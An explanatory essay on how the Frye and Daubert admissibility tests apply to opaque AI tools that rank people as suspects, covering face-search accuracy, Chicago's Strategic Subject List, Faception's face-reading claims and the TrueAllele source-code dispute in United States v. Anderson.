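# The Daubert and Frye Tests and Opaque AI Tools That Rank People as Suspects

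## What do the Frye and Daubert tests ask, and what makes an AI classifier opaque?

In American trials, ordinary witnesses mostly tell the jury what they saw or heard, but expert witnesses may also give opinions. Jurors can seldom check the science behind an opinion, so a judge first decides whether the opinion is reliable enough for them to hear. Lawyers call this gatekeeping, and judges use one of two tests to do it. The older test, from the D.C. Circuit's *Frye v. United States* (1923), requires a scientific method to be generally accepted in its field. Under the newer test, from the Supreme Court's *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the judge examines the method's reliability directly and considers general acceptance as one factor among several. Federal courts and most states now use some version of Daubert, while a few states, including California and New York, keep Frye.

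Police and border agencies use software that scores, matches or ranks people as possible offenders. Some programs compare a photograph with a database of faces, some estimate the risk that a person will offend, and some purport to detect lying. All of these are suspect-ranking tools, in that their output marks some people as more likely offenders than others. Many are also opaque, which means that nobody outside the vendor, and sometimes nobody at all, can inspect how they reached a result. Prosecutors occasionally offer this output as proof. More often, police use it as an investigative lead, which directs them to a person but is not presented to a jury.

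### Frye and general acceptance

The Frye case concerned a lie-detecting machine. In November 1920 a gunman killed Dr R. W. Brown, the president of an insurance company, in Washington, D.C. The following August James Alphonso Frye, whom police had caught forging a signature on a government cheque, confessed to the shooting. He then told his lawyers that the confession was false and that he had hoped to share the reward money with a detective. *Frye's Backstory* (2014), an article in a journal of psychiatry and law, describes what followed. The lawyers turned to William Moulton Marston, a psychologist with a law degree, who held that deception raises a person's systolic blood pressure. Marston tested Frye in jail, free of charge, and concluded that the whole confession was a lie.

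The trial judge would not let Marston testify, and accounts of the reason differ. Marston recalled an objection that the test had taken place weeks before Frye gave evidence. In another version, the judge looked through Marston's papers for five minutes and ruled the next day that lie detection was not yet "a matter of common knowledge". The jury convicted Frye of second-degree murder, and he appealed.

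The appeals court upheld the ruling in an opinion of 669 words, by the historian Jill Lepore's count in *On Evidence*. The judges wrote that courts would go a long way in admitting testimony that an expert deduces from a well-recognised principle, but that the principle must have "gained general acceptance in the particular field in which it belongs". They found that Marston's had not. They summarised the theory of his test without examining how often it gave the right answer, although some evidence on this existed. At about the time of the trial, John Larson, a pioneer of police lie detection, wrote to Marston about people in Larson's files who had lied with no appreciable change in blood pressure.

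A judge who applies Frye therefore relies on the verdict of the relevant scientists, so it matters a great deal which scientists count as relevant. California's courts look for a consensus among "a typical cross-section of the relevant, qualified scientific community", according to NCJI's *State-by-State Compendium Standards of Evidence* (2023). They also require the side offering a new technique to show that someone followed correct scientific procedures in the particular case. If few people outside the vendor have studied a commercial program, the choice of field could decide whether the court admits its results before anyone discusses accuracy.

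### Daubert, its sequels and Rule 702

Congress enacted the Federal Rules of Evidence in 1975. Rule 702, on expert witnesses, left open whether general acceptance was still necessary. In *Daubert*, a civil suit against a drug maker, the Supreme Court held that the Rules had displaced Frye in federal courts and that trial judges must assess reliability themselves. It suggested five factors, which the committee that drafts the rules restated in 2000 in a note printed with the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023):

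- whether anyone can test the technique, and whether anyone has;
- whether it has gone through peer review and publication;
- its known or potential rate of error;
- whether standards and controls govern its use;
- whether the scientific community generally accepts it.

No single factor decides the question, and judges may add others. The side offering the evidence need only show that the expert's opinion is reliable, not that it is correct. The committee also observed that, after *Daubert*, rejecting expert testimony was the exception. But it quoted with approval a federal appeals court's view that any unreliable step in an analysis makes the testimony inadmissible, whether the fault is in the method or in how it was applied. A program that passes data through several stages could have such a fault at any of them.

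Two later Supreme Court decisions developed the *Daubert* test. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), the Court allowed judges to exclude an opinion when there is "simply too great an analytical gap between the data and the opinion proffered". An expert's own assertion (*ipse dixit*) is not enough to connect the two. The Court also held that appeals courts may overturn a trial judge's ruling only for abuse of discretion, so two judges can reach opposite conclusions about similar evidence and both rulings can stand. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended gatekeeping from scientists to every kind of expert and gave judges "considerable leeway" in how they do it. A police analyst who presents a program's output in federal court therefore cannot avoid scrutiny by claiming that the work is technical rather than scientific. The Court added that general acceptance proves little when the discipline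 itself is unreliable, and gave astrology as an example.

Rule 702 now contains these requirements. A qualified expert may testify if the side calling the expert "demonstrates to the court that it is more likely than not" that four conditions hold. The expert's knowledge must help the jury. The testimony must rest on "sufficient facts or data" and be "the product of reliable principles and methods". The opinion must reflect "a reliable application of the principles and methods" to the case. A proposed Rule 707 would extend these requirements to machine output that a party offers without an expert witness.

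The words about proof were added in December 2023, but in 2000 the drafters had already placed the burden on the side offering the testimony. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the drafting committee's reporter, says that many judges had missed this. When an expert had too little data or had misapplied a sound method, those judges called the defect a matter for the jury. In effect, they asked only whether a jury *could* find the expert reliable. The amendment makes explicit that the judge must find the expert more likely than not reliable before the jury hears the testimony.

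The committee also reworded the fourth condition so that judges would look at the opinion itself and exclude one that claims more than the method supports. In an accompanying note aimed particularly at forensic experts, the committee said they should avoid claiming complete certainty when their method is subjective, and that the judge should receive an estimate of the method's error rate where possible. The committee rejected a stricter draft rule that would have required empirical studies to show that a forensic method was repeatable, reproducible and accurate for its intended use, partly because nobody could settle what counted as "forensic". The amendment does not require the judge to make any finding of reliability if no one objects to the evidence, a limit that matters a great deal for hidden software.

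### Which states use which test

Rule 702 binds federal courts, but most criminal trials take place in state courts. DeVito and Jurs, in *Scientific Models and Computer Tiers* (2025), cite six states that still apply Frye: California, Illinois, Minnesota, New York, Pennsylvania and Washington. Other sources differ slightly. NCJI adds North Dakota, and lists Montana, New Mexico, Oregon and South Carolina as states with their own standards. Matthiesen, Wickert & Lehrer's *Admissibility of Expert Testimony in All 50 States* (2018, updated March 2026), a law firm's chart, lists Hawaii, Idaho and Indiana as using a modified approach.

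Jurisdictions have been moving towards Daubert. The District of Columbia's local courts gave up Frye in 2016. Florida followed in 2019, seven months after its supreme court had reaffirmed Frye, and Maryland did so in 2020. Georgia extended Daubert to criminal cases in 2022, and New Jersey adopted a similar standard for criminal cases in 2023.

Daubert states apply the test differently, though. Alabama applies it only to scientific testimony; other experts need only be qualified and helpful. Alaska's supreme court declined to follow *Kumho Tire*, which extended Daubert to non-scientific experts. In either state, a lawyer might avoid the test by presenting a face-search analyst as a skilled technician. Connecticut's courts usually end a Daubert inquiry once they find a method generally accepted, which in practice brings them close to Frye.

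### How a classifier turns data into a ranking

A classifier is a program that assigns a person, image or record to a category, usually using a numerical score. Programmers wrote the rules in older software, but in machine learning they supply examples and a mathematical procedure derives the rules from them.

Consider an invented tool that scores people as possible burglars from three facts: their past arrests, the distance in kilometres from their home to the scene, and whether their phone was nearby. The developers first collect training data, meaning past cases in which they know, or think they know, who did it. They express each case as numbers and attach a label, 1 for a burglar and 0 for anyone else. The program starts with arbitrary weights, one for each fact. It computes a score for every training case, measures how far the scores fall from the labels, and shifts the weights slightly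 in whatever direction shrinks the error. It repeats this until the weights settle. Suppose they settle here:

*z* = −3 + 0.4 × (arrests) − 0.3 × (distance) + 2 × (phone nearby: 1 or 0)

A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then squeezes *z* into a score between 0 and 1. Three people come out as follows.

| Person | Arrests | Distance | Phone nearby | *z* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 2 km | yes | −0.4 | 0.40 |
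| B | 0 | 1 km | yes | −1.3 | 0.21 |
| C | 5 | 10 km | no | −4.0 | 0.02 |

Sorting the scores gives the ranking A, B, C. To turn the ranking into a decision, the agency or vendor must choose a threshold, which the training data cannot determine. At 0.3 the tool flags only A, and at 0.2 it flags B as well. Lowering the threshold catches more burglars but also raises the false positive rate, the share of innocent people the tool flags.

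The tool will rank someone first even if the burglar is not among the three. A's score means a 40 per cent chance of guilt only if the people now under examination resemble the training cases, including in the base rate, the share who really are burglars. If the training labels record arrests, the weights will reflect past policing as well as past burglary. Finding out how well the tool works requires a validation study, which tests it on cases whose true answers are known and which were not used in training.

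In *An Introduction to Artificial Intelligence for Federal Judges*, Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt (2023) tell judges to treat AI output as a prediction. They suggest asking how often a system gives false positives and false negatives, and whether it performs as well in real use as in the laboratory.

Most modern image software replaces the single weighted sum with a neural network, in which layers of such sums feed into one another and there can be millions of weights. A typical face-search program uses a network to convert each face into a long list of numbers, so that two photographs of the same person yield similar lists. The program then scores how similar the police photograph's list is to each list in the database and returns the highest-scoring faces as a candidate list.

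### Secrecy, complexity and missing records

Anyone with the burglary tool's four numbers could check it with a pocket calculator. Lawyers tend to call any tool that is hard to check this way a "black box", but they use the phrase for several different obstacles, which have quite different remedies.

One obstacle is trade secrecy. The vendor withholds the source code (the human-readable instructions that make up the program), the weights or the training data because competitors might copy them. A court can remove this obstacle by ordering the vendor to disclose them to the defence's expert, on terms that forbid the expert to share them.

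Complexity is a harder problem than secrecy. *AI for Judges* (Baker, Hobart and Mittelsteadt, 2021) explains that people may be unable to understand a neural network's internal calculations even though people designed the algorithm that drives them. DeVito and Jurs base their scheme of admissibility on the difference between complexity and secrecy. They would admit evidence from a proprietary system only after the court and the opposing side had received its code and data. They would exclude all evidence from an inherently opaque system, a description they apply to many neural networks, because they argue that its structure makes it impossible for a court to assess reliability.

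That last step is open to challenge. A defence expert could not learn from a list of a million weights why the network placed one face above another. But an expert with a working copy could run it on thousands of faces whose identities are known and count the mistakes, and testing and error rates are two of the five Daubert factors. Disclosure can therefore make a complex tool testable even if its rankings remain unexplained. DeVito and Jurs could still reply that Rule 702 also requires a reliable application to the particular case, and an average error rate is little help in judging whether the tool erred on one blurred photograph of one person. The disagreement is over how much explanation the law should demand beyond testing.

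Missing records can also make a classifier opaque, though they receive less attention than secrecy or complexity. Even when a program is public and simple, it may be impossible to reconstruct what it did on a given day because nobody kept the photograph that the officer submitted, the software version, the threshold or the rest of the candidate list. Baker and colleagues note that software such as Google's search algorithm changes from one day to the next, and they urge judges to ask whether an AI-assisted judicial decision has been documented well enough for an appeal court to review it. Police searches need the same documentation. If the vendor has archived the old version and the old database, an expert may be able to repeat the search. Otherwise, the only remedy is a duty to keep records from the start, because disclosure cannot supply records that no one made.

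One face search can have all of these problems. A court order for the source code would then remove the secrecy, but the defence still could not interpret the network or repeat the search.

### Admissibility, disclosure and weight

Courts use Frye and Daubert to decide whether a jury may hear a piece of evidence, but separate law governs whether the defence may inspect the tool behind it. Baker and colleagues treat access to an algorithm or its data as a matter of discovery, the process by which each side obtains information from the other, and of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Defendants may also invoke the Sixth Amendment right to confront the witnesses against them, though DeVito and Jurs doubt that this right adds much in practice for machine evidence. They rely on due process, which in their view entitles an accused person to the code and, where necessary,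 to an expert who can read it.

Once the judge admits evidence, the jury decides its weight, meaning how far to believe it. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court said that cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful jury instructions are the proper ways to attack "shaky but admissible" evidence.

Whether a judge admits a program's output, whether the defence gets to see its source code, and whether the jury believes it are separate questions. A judge may admit the output on the basis of validation studies and refuse the defence the source code, as most courts have done with DNA software. Another may order disclosure, hear what the defence's expert found, and still admit the output. A program whose code anyone can download may fail under Daubert because nobody has measured its error rate. A jury may also disbelieve a tool that the judge found reliable enough to admit.

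They also depend on one another, which is one reason people confuse them. A defence lawyer who cannot examine a tool will struggle to show the judge why it should be excluded, and will have little to ask about in cross-examination if it is admitted. When a judge treats a flaw in closed software as a matter of weight, the jury must rely on the defence to challenge it, but the defence has no means of preparing that challenge. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for judges, now has a chapter on AI. Dellefave (2026), in *What the New Reference Manual for Scientific Evidence Teaches Us About AI*, concludes from it that discovery about algorithms, training data and bias will shape disputes over admissibility.

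In principle, the burden of proof should help the defence, because the side offering the evidence must show that it is reliable. A prosecutor who cannot give an error rate because the vendor will not release one therefore has a gap in the prosecution's case. How much this helps a defendant depends on what the judge will accept in place of inspecting the tool, especially whether the vendor's own studies are enough.

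## Which police tools rank people as suspects, and how well do they work?

Some suspect-ranking tools have been tested far more than others. A US government laboratory has measured the accuracy of face-search software on databases of millions of people. In Chicago, outside researchers studied a system that scored named individuals, but they examined only its first version and did not test its predictions. For software marketed as able to recognise a terrorist from facial features, the best-known accuracy figure comes from the company that sells it.

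| Tool | Input | Output | What the officer sees | What tends to stay secret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face search | A photograph of an unknown person and a database of known faces | A similarity score for each face in the database | The highest-scoring faces, in order | The network's weights and training data |
| Score for a named person | Police records, such as arrests and shootings | An estimate of future risk | A number or risk tier beside a name | The formula, and the score itself from the person it describes |
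| Face-reading classifier | A photograph or video of a face | A yes or no for a category such as "terrorist" | Whether the face fits the category | The training data, the weights and the test results |

A few products fit none of these rows, among them Cybercheck, which purports to place suspects near crime scenes using traces they leave online.

### Face searches

The agency that runs a face search decides how many of the best matches an officer will see. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives an example in which the eight best scores run from 3.142 down to 0.016. The agency running the search can set the program to return a fixed number of candidates, here eight, however low the scores at the bottom. Or it can set a threshold, say 3.0, so that only the top candidate appears and many searches return nobody. Investigators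 generally work from a fixed-length list because a person will check it, while thresholds suit systems that run without a reviewer.

The software returns a fixed-length list of eight people, even when the offender is not in the database. Grother puts its false alarm rate when the offender is missing at 100 per cent.

Clearview AI sells face search to police. According to Grother, its search applies a score threshold that the investigator can lower. In his example, a search with the threshold at 45 returns nothing, and a second search at 42 returns two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. Unless someone kept a record of both searches, a defence lawyer would not learn that the first found nothing.

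NIST tests face recognition software without seeing how it works. Developers send compiled programs, and NIST runs them on photographs that the developers have never had. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, reported searches of a database of 12 million people. With good portraits, and when the right person was in the database, the best programs failed to rank that person first in about 0.1 per cent of searches. When NIST set thresholds so that only one in a thousand searches for people not in the database returned any match, the two best programs missed between 3 and 5 per cent of the people who were in it, and the other leading programs missed more than 8 per cent.

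The software has improved since then. For a 2026 demonstration, Grother added a 2004 portrait of himself to a database of 12 million other people and searched it with ten programs. Photographs of him in shadow, and one in full profile, returned the old portrait as the top match with a high score. A few pictures still gave poor results, including one for which the portrait was not in the top fifty. A test of one man's photographs can't establish an error rate, but it shows how much variation in pose and lighting the programs can now tolerate.

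Vendors promote their NIST results. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that it had come first in every type of mugshot search, including the one with 12 million people. It also said it had cut its errors on visa and border photographs by more than 40 per cent since its 2025 entry. ROC (2025), an American company, advertised a search of 12 million records in 1.45 seconds. No human examiner could look through a database of that size, which is a large part of the case for the technology.

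The photographs police have are often much worse than mugshots. *Peepers & Pixels* (2025), a paper on how police use these searches, describes the software as nearly perfect in experiments with good images, but notes that investigators often start from low-quality surveillance video. None of the six sets of photographs in NIST's 2021 test came from surveillance cameras. The closest to surveillance images may be the pictures from self-service kiosks for registered travellers, which were not designed for face recognition. Many cut off part of the face or showed the person looking down, and error rates often exceeded 20 per cent even for the more accurate programs. NIST has since added a separate evaluation using video of people who are not posing for the camera.

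Poor images can also produce false matches. Grother gives an example in which a face only 32 by 24 pixels received a high similarity score against a stranger's. An officer who expects blurred pictures to return only weak scores could therefore be badly misled.

The age of the database photograph also affects accuracy, especially for people police first photographed in their teens. Grother reports results for a 2024 Clearview program that searched 1.6 million border photographs. Ten years after young teenagers were photographed, the program missed 15.5 per cent of the women and 22.3 per cent of the men.

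False matches are also far more common for some groups than for others. In Grother's results, one program using a single threshold returned a wrong person in about 1 in 16 searches for East Asian women and roughly 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. The gap varies by program, and IDEMIA Public Security says its own is in NIST's top tier for fairness in false positives.

A court would need to know which program the police ran before relying on any of these figures. NIST tests prototypes from developers' laboratories, and an agency may be using a program that is years older. When Grother compared two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart, programs from 2024 and 2025 matched them strongly, but two programs from 2014 failed to match them.

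Police agencies answer many of these worries by pointing out that an examiner reviews the candidates before anyone acts. Guidelines quoted in *Peepers & Pixels* call this step "arguably the most important". But according to Grother, software is now far better than people at comparing strangers' faces, particularly when the people are tired, hurried or untrained. The examiner's task is also unusually hard because the program selects the people in the database who look most like the suspect.

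Examiners can rule out a candidate by noticing a small feature that appears in one picture and not the other, and they can consider other facts about the case. Even so, police in Michigan and New Jersey arrested the wrong men, Robert Williams and Nijeer Parks, after face searches. For a suspect identified this way, the error rate that matters is that of the software and the examiner together, but NIST's search benchmark measures only the software.

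### Scores for named people

Unlike a face search, which starts from a picture of someone connected with a crime, a person score starts from a name and estimates what that person will do or suffer in the future. Chicago's police began using such scores in 2012, and their Strategic Subject List, which the press called the "heat list", became the standard example.

Researchers at the Illinois Institute of Technology built the model. Its first version drew on findings that homicide victims had often been arrested with other people who were later killed. For each person with an arrest record, the program counted links to homicide victims over the previous five years. Two people had a direct link if police had arrested them together, and an indirect link if each had been arrested with the same third person. Recent links counted for more, and each additional link raised the estimated risk by more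 than the one before. For some people, the formula gave a risk thousands of times that of the general public. The developers considered these figures unstable and capped the scores at "500+".

Police staff then edited the results. They planned to give each of the 22 districts its 20 highest-scoring people, plus everyone who scored 500 or more, but they also used police intelligence to decide whom to list. In March 2013 they sent district commanders 426 names, with very little guidance on what to do about them.

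Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, evaluated this pilot for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. They compared people on the list with a group drawn from 17,754 other arrestees with links to homicide victims. Assigning people to the list at random would have given the most reliable test, but the department would not do this. The comparison was still possible because the department had left some people with high scores off the list. The researchers weighted the comparison group to closely match the people on the list in age, arrests and previous contact with police, adjusted for the remaining differences in risk score, and followed both groups for a year.

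The researchers found no sign that the list protected anyone. People on it were as likely as the comparison group to become victims of a murder or a shooting. Homicides in the city fell, but the decline had begun months before the list appeared. The only significant difference among the five outcomes the researchers compared was that police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest people on the list for a shooting as people in the comparison group.

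The department's explanation was that officers had looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. If that is right, police had used a model for predicting homicide *victims* to find offenders, without any test of whether it could find them.

The evidence for this is limited, though. The estimate rests on nine arrests of people on the list, and the researchers had dates for only five of the shootings. Police staff had also chosen the names using intelligence that the researchers could not see. The people they picked may have been more involved in violence than their records suggested. If so, some of the extra arrests would reflect the staff's knowledge rather than the list's influence.

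Of the 405 people killed in Chicago that year, three were on the list. People on it were 233 times as likely as the average resident to become homicide victims, so the ranking did contain information, but 423 of the 426 were not killed. Saunders and colleagues said they had evaluated how police used the predictions, not whether the model was valid.

The Chicago Police Department relied on that distinction in *CPD Welcomes the Opportunity to Comment on Recently Published RAND Review* (2016). It accepted that the early intervention had shown no benefit, but called the findings outdated. By then it was using version 5, which was based mainly on a person's own recent history of being shot, attacked or arrested for violence or weapons. The department said this version was more than three times as accurate as the first, and that no version used race, gender or ethnicity, a person's neighbourhood,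 or "which gang he or she is a member of".

Upturn's *What is the system trying to predict?* quotes Miles Wernick, one of the model's developers, comparing the approach to research on smoking and lung cancer. Not every smoker gets the disease, but smoking greatly raises the risk, and he argued that the same kind of reasoning applies to violence. His team also reported that 29 per cent of the 400 people ranked highest were involved in gun violence within 18 months. That would be a large improvement on the first version, though about seven in ten were not involved. The figure combines victims with offenders, so it doesn't show how many of the 400 had shot anyone.

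No independent evaluator seems to have checked these claims at the time. The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that neither the department nor RAND had evaluated versions 2 to 5. It also listed gang affiliation among the inputs to version 5. That is hard to reconcile with the department's assurance, unless the department meant only that the model ignored *which* gang a person belonged to.

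By July 2018 the list had grown from 426 names to 399,412. Version 5 scored everyone whom police had arrested in the previous four years, whatever the charge. It counted arrests even when a court had acquitted the person or prosecutors had dropped the case. A person with a gunshot wound and no arrest record received no score, although the tool was meant to identify likely victims. Nobody updated the scores between August 2016 and January 2019. The Chicago Office of Inspector General called the scores unreliable because of problems like these, not because it had tested the predictions against later events.

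All sworn officers could look up the scores on an internal dashboard, whether or not their work required it. From March 2015 officers also mentioned the scores in arrest reports, which other agencies could read, and the department sometimes sent prosecutors records that included a defendant's score. District commanders may have used a high score as one of ten criteria for a programme of tougher prosecution for repeat offenders. Some readers misunderstood the scores. One commander thought that about 95 per cent of the people with a score were gang members or associates, but the department had confirmed gang membership for only 16.3 per cent.

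The *Chicago Sun-Times* obtained an anonymised set of the system's data only after a legal battle (Upturn, 2017). In August 2019, when the police told the inspector general that they planned to abandon the system, they still had not received the algorithm from the Illinois Institute of Technology. A defendant who had won an order for the department's files might therefore have obtained the scores without the formula used to calculate them.

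The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019. The ACLU of Illinois, a civil liberties group, welcomed the end of what it called "secret" databases. It said that they had disproportionately covered people of colour and that police should never have used them. The inspector general's figures suggest one cause of this disparity, because the racial make-up of the people with scores matched that of the people Chicago police arrested. Only people who had been arrested got a score, so leaving race out of the formula could not prevent the disparity.

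In *Person-Based Predictive Policing*, John Hollywood, one of the RAND evaluators, takes a more sympathetic view of what the police intended. He argues that the public feared a system for punishing future criminals, when the models mostly predicted who would be shot and the police never settled on a response. He judges the forecasts statistically valid but too weak and too general to guide action. People face a high risk of being shot for very different reasons, and officers could not tell from a single number which reason applied.

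In focused deterrence, police and community workers warn the people at highest risk and offer them help. R Street Institute's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* cites a review of two dozen evaluations, most of which found clear reductions in violence. Saunders and colleagues note that police and community groups had picked the participants in such programmes by hand. Supporters of scoring can point to these results, which are evidence for the intervention but don't show whether an algorithm would choose the right people.

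Other agencies have used simpler scores. In Los Angeles, a programme called LASER identified "chronic offenders" largely by counting their contacts with police, and officers were told to look out for them and arrest them when warranted. The sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, gave people points for arrests and for having been a suspect, and took points off as they aged and as time passed since their last arrest. Deputies visited the people it selected. According to Hollywood, a federally sponsored assessment found that deputies took little further action on average. However, the *Tampa Bay Times* reported cases of intimidation and harassment. Both scores depended partly on earlier police attention, so an officer's suspicion could raise someone's score, which could then be used to justify suspecting them further.

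The number of such systems still in use is uncertain. Hollywood estimated that their operational presence in 2024 was "near zero", partly because a web search that June found so little sign of agencies using them. The search is weak evidence because agencies have no need to advertise these tools. In Chicago, the data became public only after a newspaper's legal fight. Hollywood speculates that departments fear legal and reputational damage if they appear to punish people for things they have not done.

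### Classifiers that claim to read character from a face

Unlike face-search software, which tries to identify the person in a picture, the Israeli start-up Faception claimed to tell from a face alone what kind of person it belonged to. Its chief executive, Shai Gilboa, told The Washington Post for *Terrorist or pedophile?* (2016) that the company had built 15 classifiers, which judged certain traits with 80 per cent accuracy. The categories included extroverts, geniuses, great poker players, white-collar criminals, paedophiles and terrorists. Gilboa theorised that DNA determines personality and also shapes the face, so the face carries "a kind of signal" about character.

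Faception said that a homeland security agency had signed a contract to use its technology to help identify terrorists. The agency's identity is unclear. IBTimes UK's *Terrorists and paedophiles to be spotted by new Israeli facial imaging technology* named US Homeland Security, but Computerworld's *Faception can allegedly tell if you're a terrorist* (2016) and ISRAEL21c's *Terrorist or criminal?* described the customer as unnamed. A critical article in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of reports about AI failures, put the contract's claimed value at $750,000.

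The company offered two demonstrations. Before a poker tournament with 50 amateur players, it compared their photographs with those of professionals and named the four it expected to do best. Two of the four were among the three finalists. Random picks would do that well about once in 70 tournaments, so the result is a little surprising. But it was a single event, and the organiser shared investors with Faception. The program could also have picked out serious players by their age, sex or dress, even if facial structure has no link to skill.

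The other demonstration concerned the Paris attacks. Faception said its software had classed nine of the 11 attackers as suspected terrorists without prior knowledge of their involvement, according to IBTimes UK. That figure can't show how well the software works without the number of innocent people it would also have flagged, because a program that labelled everybody a terrorist would have flagged all 11 attackers.

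The claim of 80 per cent accuracy has a similar gap, because it does not separate the terrorists the program misses from the innocent people it flags. The critical article in the AI Incident Database wrongly concluded from this figure that one in five people the program labelled as terrorists would be innocent. The proportion would be far higher, because terrorism is so rare that almost everyone the program examined would be innocent.

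Scientists consulted by The Washington Post doubted the whole idea. Alexander Todorov, a Princeton psychologist who studies how people perceive faces, called the evidence that such judgements are accurate "extremely weak" and likened the product to physiognomy, the discredited practice of reading character from features. The computer scientist Pedro Domingos described a program that had learned to tell wolves from dogs almost perfectly, but only by relying on the snow in the background of all the wolf photographs. A face classifier could go wrong in the same way if its developers took their criminals from police mugshots and everyone else from ordinary portraits. It could then score well by recognising the lighting and expressions typical of a police station.

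*Hide your face?* (2016), a post on Oxford University's Practical Ethics blog, argued that even if the classifier worked, it could at best detect a disposition to commit crime, because a person's face is the same whether or not they have committed one. It could not distinguish someone who had acted on that disposition from someone who never would. The shape of a face has no bearing on who carried out a particular attack, which is what a detective needs to know.

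Gilboa said that governments should weigh the results alongside other sources, and that he would never release the classifiers for negative traits to the public. Restricting them may prevent some abuse, but it also prevents outside scientists from testing Faception's software the way NIST tests face searches.

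## Is a secret program admissible if it can be tested?

Courts have examined closed forensic software most often in cases about DNA mixtures. Police who use these programs usually have a suspect already and want to know whether that person's DNA is in a sample, so the programs do a different job from a face search. But the defence still needs a way to check the results, as it would if prosecutors offered the output of any secret suspect-ranking tool as proof. Most judges have answered that outsiders can test the program, and have let the vendor keep its source code secret.

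TrueAllele and its main rival, STRmix, dominate the American cases. Cybergenetics, a private company in Pittsburgh, makes TrueAllele and treats its source code as a trade secret. Public institutes in New Zealand and South Australia developed STRmix and have never claimed trade secrecy for it, according to Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head*.

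### What the software computes

Forensic laboratories compare DNA at a standard set of chromosome locations called loci. At each locus a short sequence repeats, and the number of repeats varies from person to person, with each variant called an allele. Everyone has two alleles at each locus, one from each parent, so an analyst with a sample from a single person only has to check whether its alleles match the suspect's.

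A gun that several people have touched gives a much messier result. Three alleles at one locus could come from two people or from three. Some alleles may be missing because there was too little DNA, contamination may add others, and the laboratory's copying process creates false peaks that can hide real ones. The analyst estimates how many people contributed and enters that number into the program. The program then tries combinations of DNA profiles and calculates how well each one fits the measurements. The trial judge Lemieux (2025) explained in *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* that STRmix generates millions of hypothetical profiles in this way.

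The program reports a likelihood ratio, which compares two explanations of the same data. Suppose a clean sample from one person shows a pair of alleles that one person in ten carries, and the suspect carries it too. The laboratory would certainly find that pair if the suspect left the sample, but would have a one in ten chance of finding it if a random stranger did. The likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10, and the ratios from ten independent loci like this one would multiply to 10 billion. Mixtures need a harder calculation, because many combinations of people could have produced the same alleles, but the result has the same meaning. A ratio above 1 supports the explanation that includes the suspect, and a ratio below 1 supports the one that doesn't.

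The odds that the suspect touched the gun depend on both the ratio and the other evidence, such as whether the suspect was in the country at the time.

### *United States v. Anderson*

Pennsylvania State Police, searching under a warrant, found a gun in a bag that also held two loaded magazines and Hunter Anderson's ID. Anderson, who was on parole, was in the same bedroom. The state's crime laboratory found DNA from several people on the gun but could not determine whether any of it was Anderson's. Police sent the laboratory's data to Cybergenetics, whose TrueAllele program calculated a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion. This means the DNA mixture was 11.5 trillion times as probable if Anderson had contributed to it as it would be if some other Caucasian person had contributed instead.

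Anderson asked the trial judge to exclude the result. At a two-day hearing, Mark Perlin, the founder of Cybergenetics, testified for the government, and two experts testified for the defence. The judge ruled the evidence admissible. Anderson then pleaded guilty to unlawful possession of a firearm while keeping the right to appeal the ruling on the DNA evidence, so no jury heard the 11.5 trillion figure. The sentence was 78 months in prison.

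On appeal, the Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, ruled for the government in March 2026. Bove (2026), in *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson*, wrote for the court that TrueAllele was "reliable enough" and that the defence should raise its alleged flaws in cross-examination. On the first *Daubert* factor, the court asked whether outsiders could show the program to be wrong. They could, because a laboratory can mix DNA from known people and check whether the program includes someone whose DNA is absent or excludes someone whose DNA is present. The government also identified 42 validation studies, and Cybergenetics had run the data from Anderson's case through five programs from unaffiliated developers, all of which gave similar likelihood ratios.

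The defence had received a good deal to work with:

- the algorithm, meaning the method that the source code puts into practice;
- the use of a computer running TrueAllele, with the profiles from the gun and from Anderson and about 27,000 others from a university laboratory;
- records of tests on the part of the program that separates a mixture into individual profiles and the part that calculates the ratio;
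- a log of changes to the source code, including bug fixes.

Anderson also wanted the source code. Bove answered that *Daubert* required only that the defence be able to test the program, which these materials already allowed. The defence could also compare them with the rival programs' source code, which was readily accessible. Bove called anything more "a fishing expedition". On fairness, Bove said that *Daubert* "is not a criminal discovery device" and that other rules oblige prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the defence. But those rules cover what the prosecution team possesses, and prosecutors do not normally possess a vendor's source code. Unless a court counts the vendor as part of the team, a defendant may be unable to get the code under either *Daubert* or the disclosure rules.

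The government's main error figure was a false positive rate of 0.005 per cent, or one in 20,000, from a 2014 study that Perlin had carried out with Virginia's forensic science department. He put the rate for human analysts at 2 to 6 per cent. False positives in the Virginia study became rarer as the likelihood ratio rose, so he estimated the chance of a false positive in Anderson's case at about one in 146 trillion.

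Nobody could observe a rate that low by counting mistakes, so it must be derived from the model's mathematics. If a program's probabilities are correct, the likelihood ratios of people who contributed nothing to a mixture will average 1, so no more than one such person in *x* can receive a ratio of *x* or higher. A huge ratio then implies a tiny error rate. But a coding fault or a poor model could make the probabilities incorrect, and this calculation would not reveal that or account for a mislabelled swab.

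The defence argued that software contains an average of six errors per thousand lines of code. TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines when Perlin described it to a New Jersey court, so that rate would mean about a thousand errors. But the defence could not identify one that affected a likelihood ratio. One of Anderson's experts had seen TrueAllele's code under a protective order in an earlier case, *United States v. Ellis*, though with less access than he wanted. He identified no specific fault at Anderson's hearing, and Anderson's lawyers did not ask the *Ellis* court to relax its order so that he could present one. Bove called the remaining argument "little more than defense speculation".

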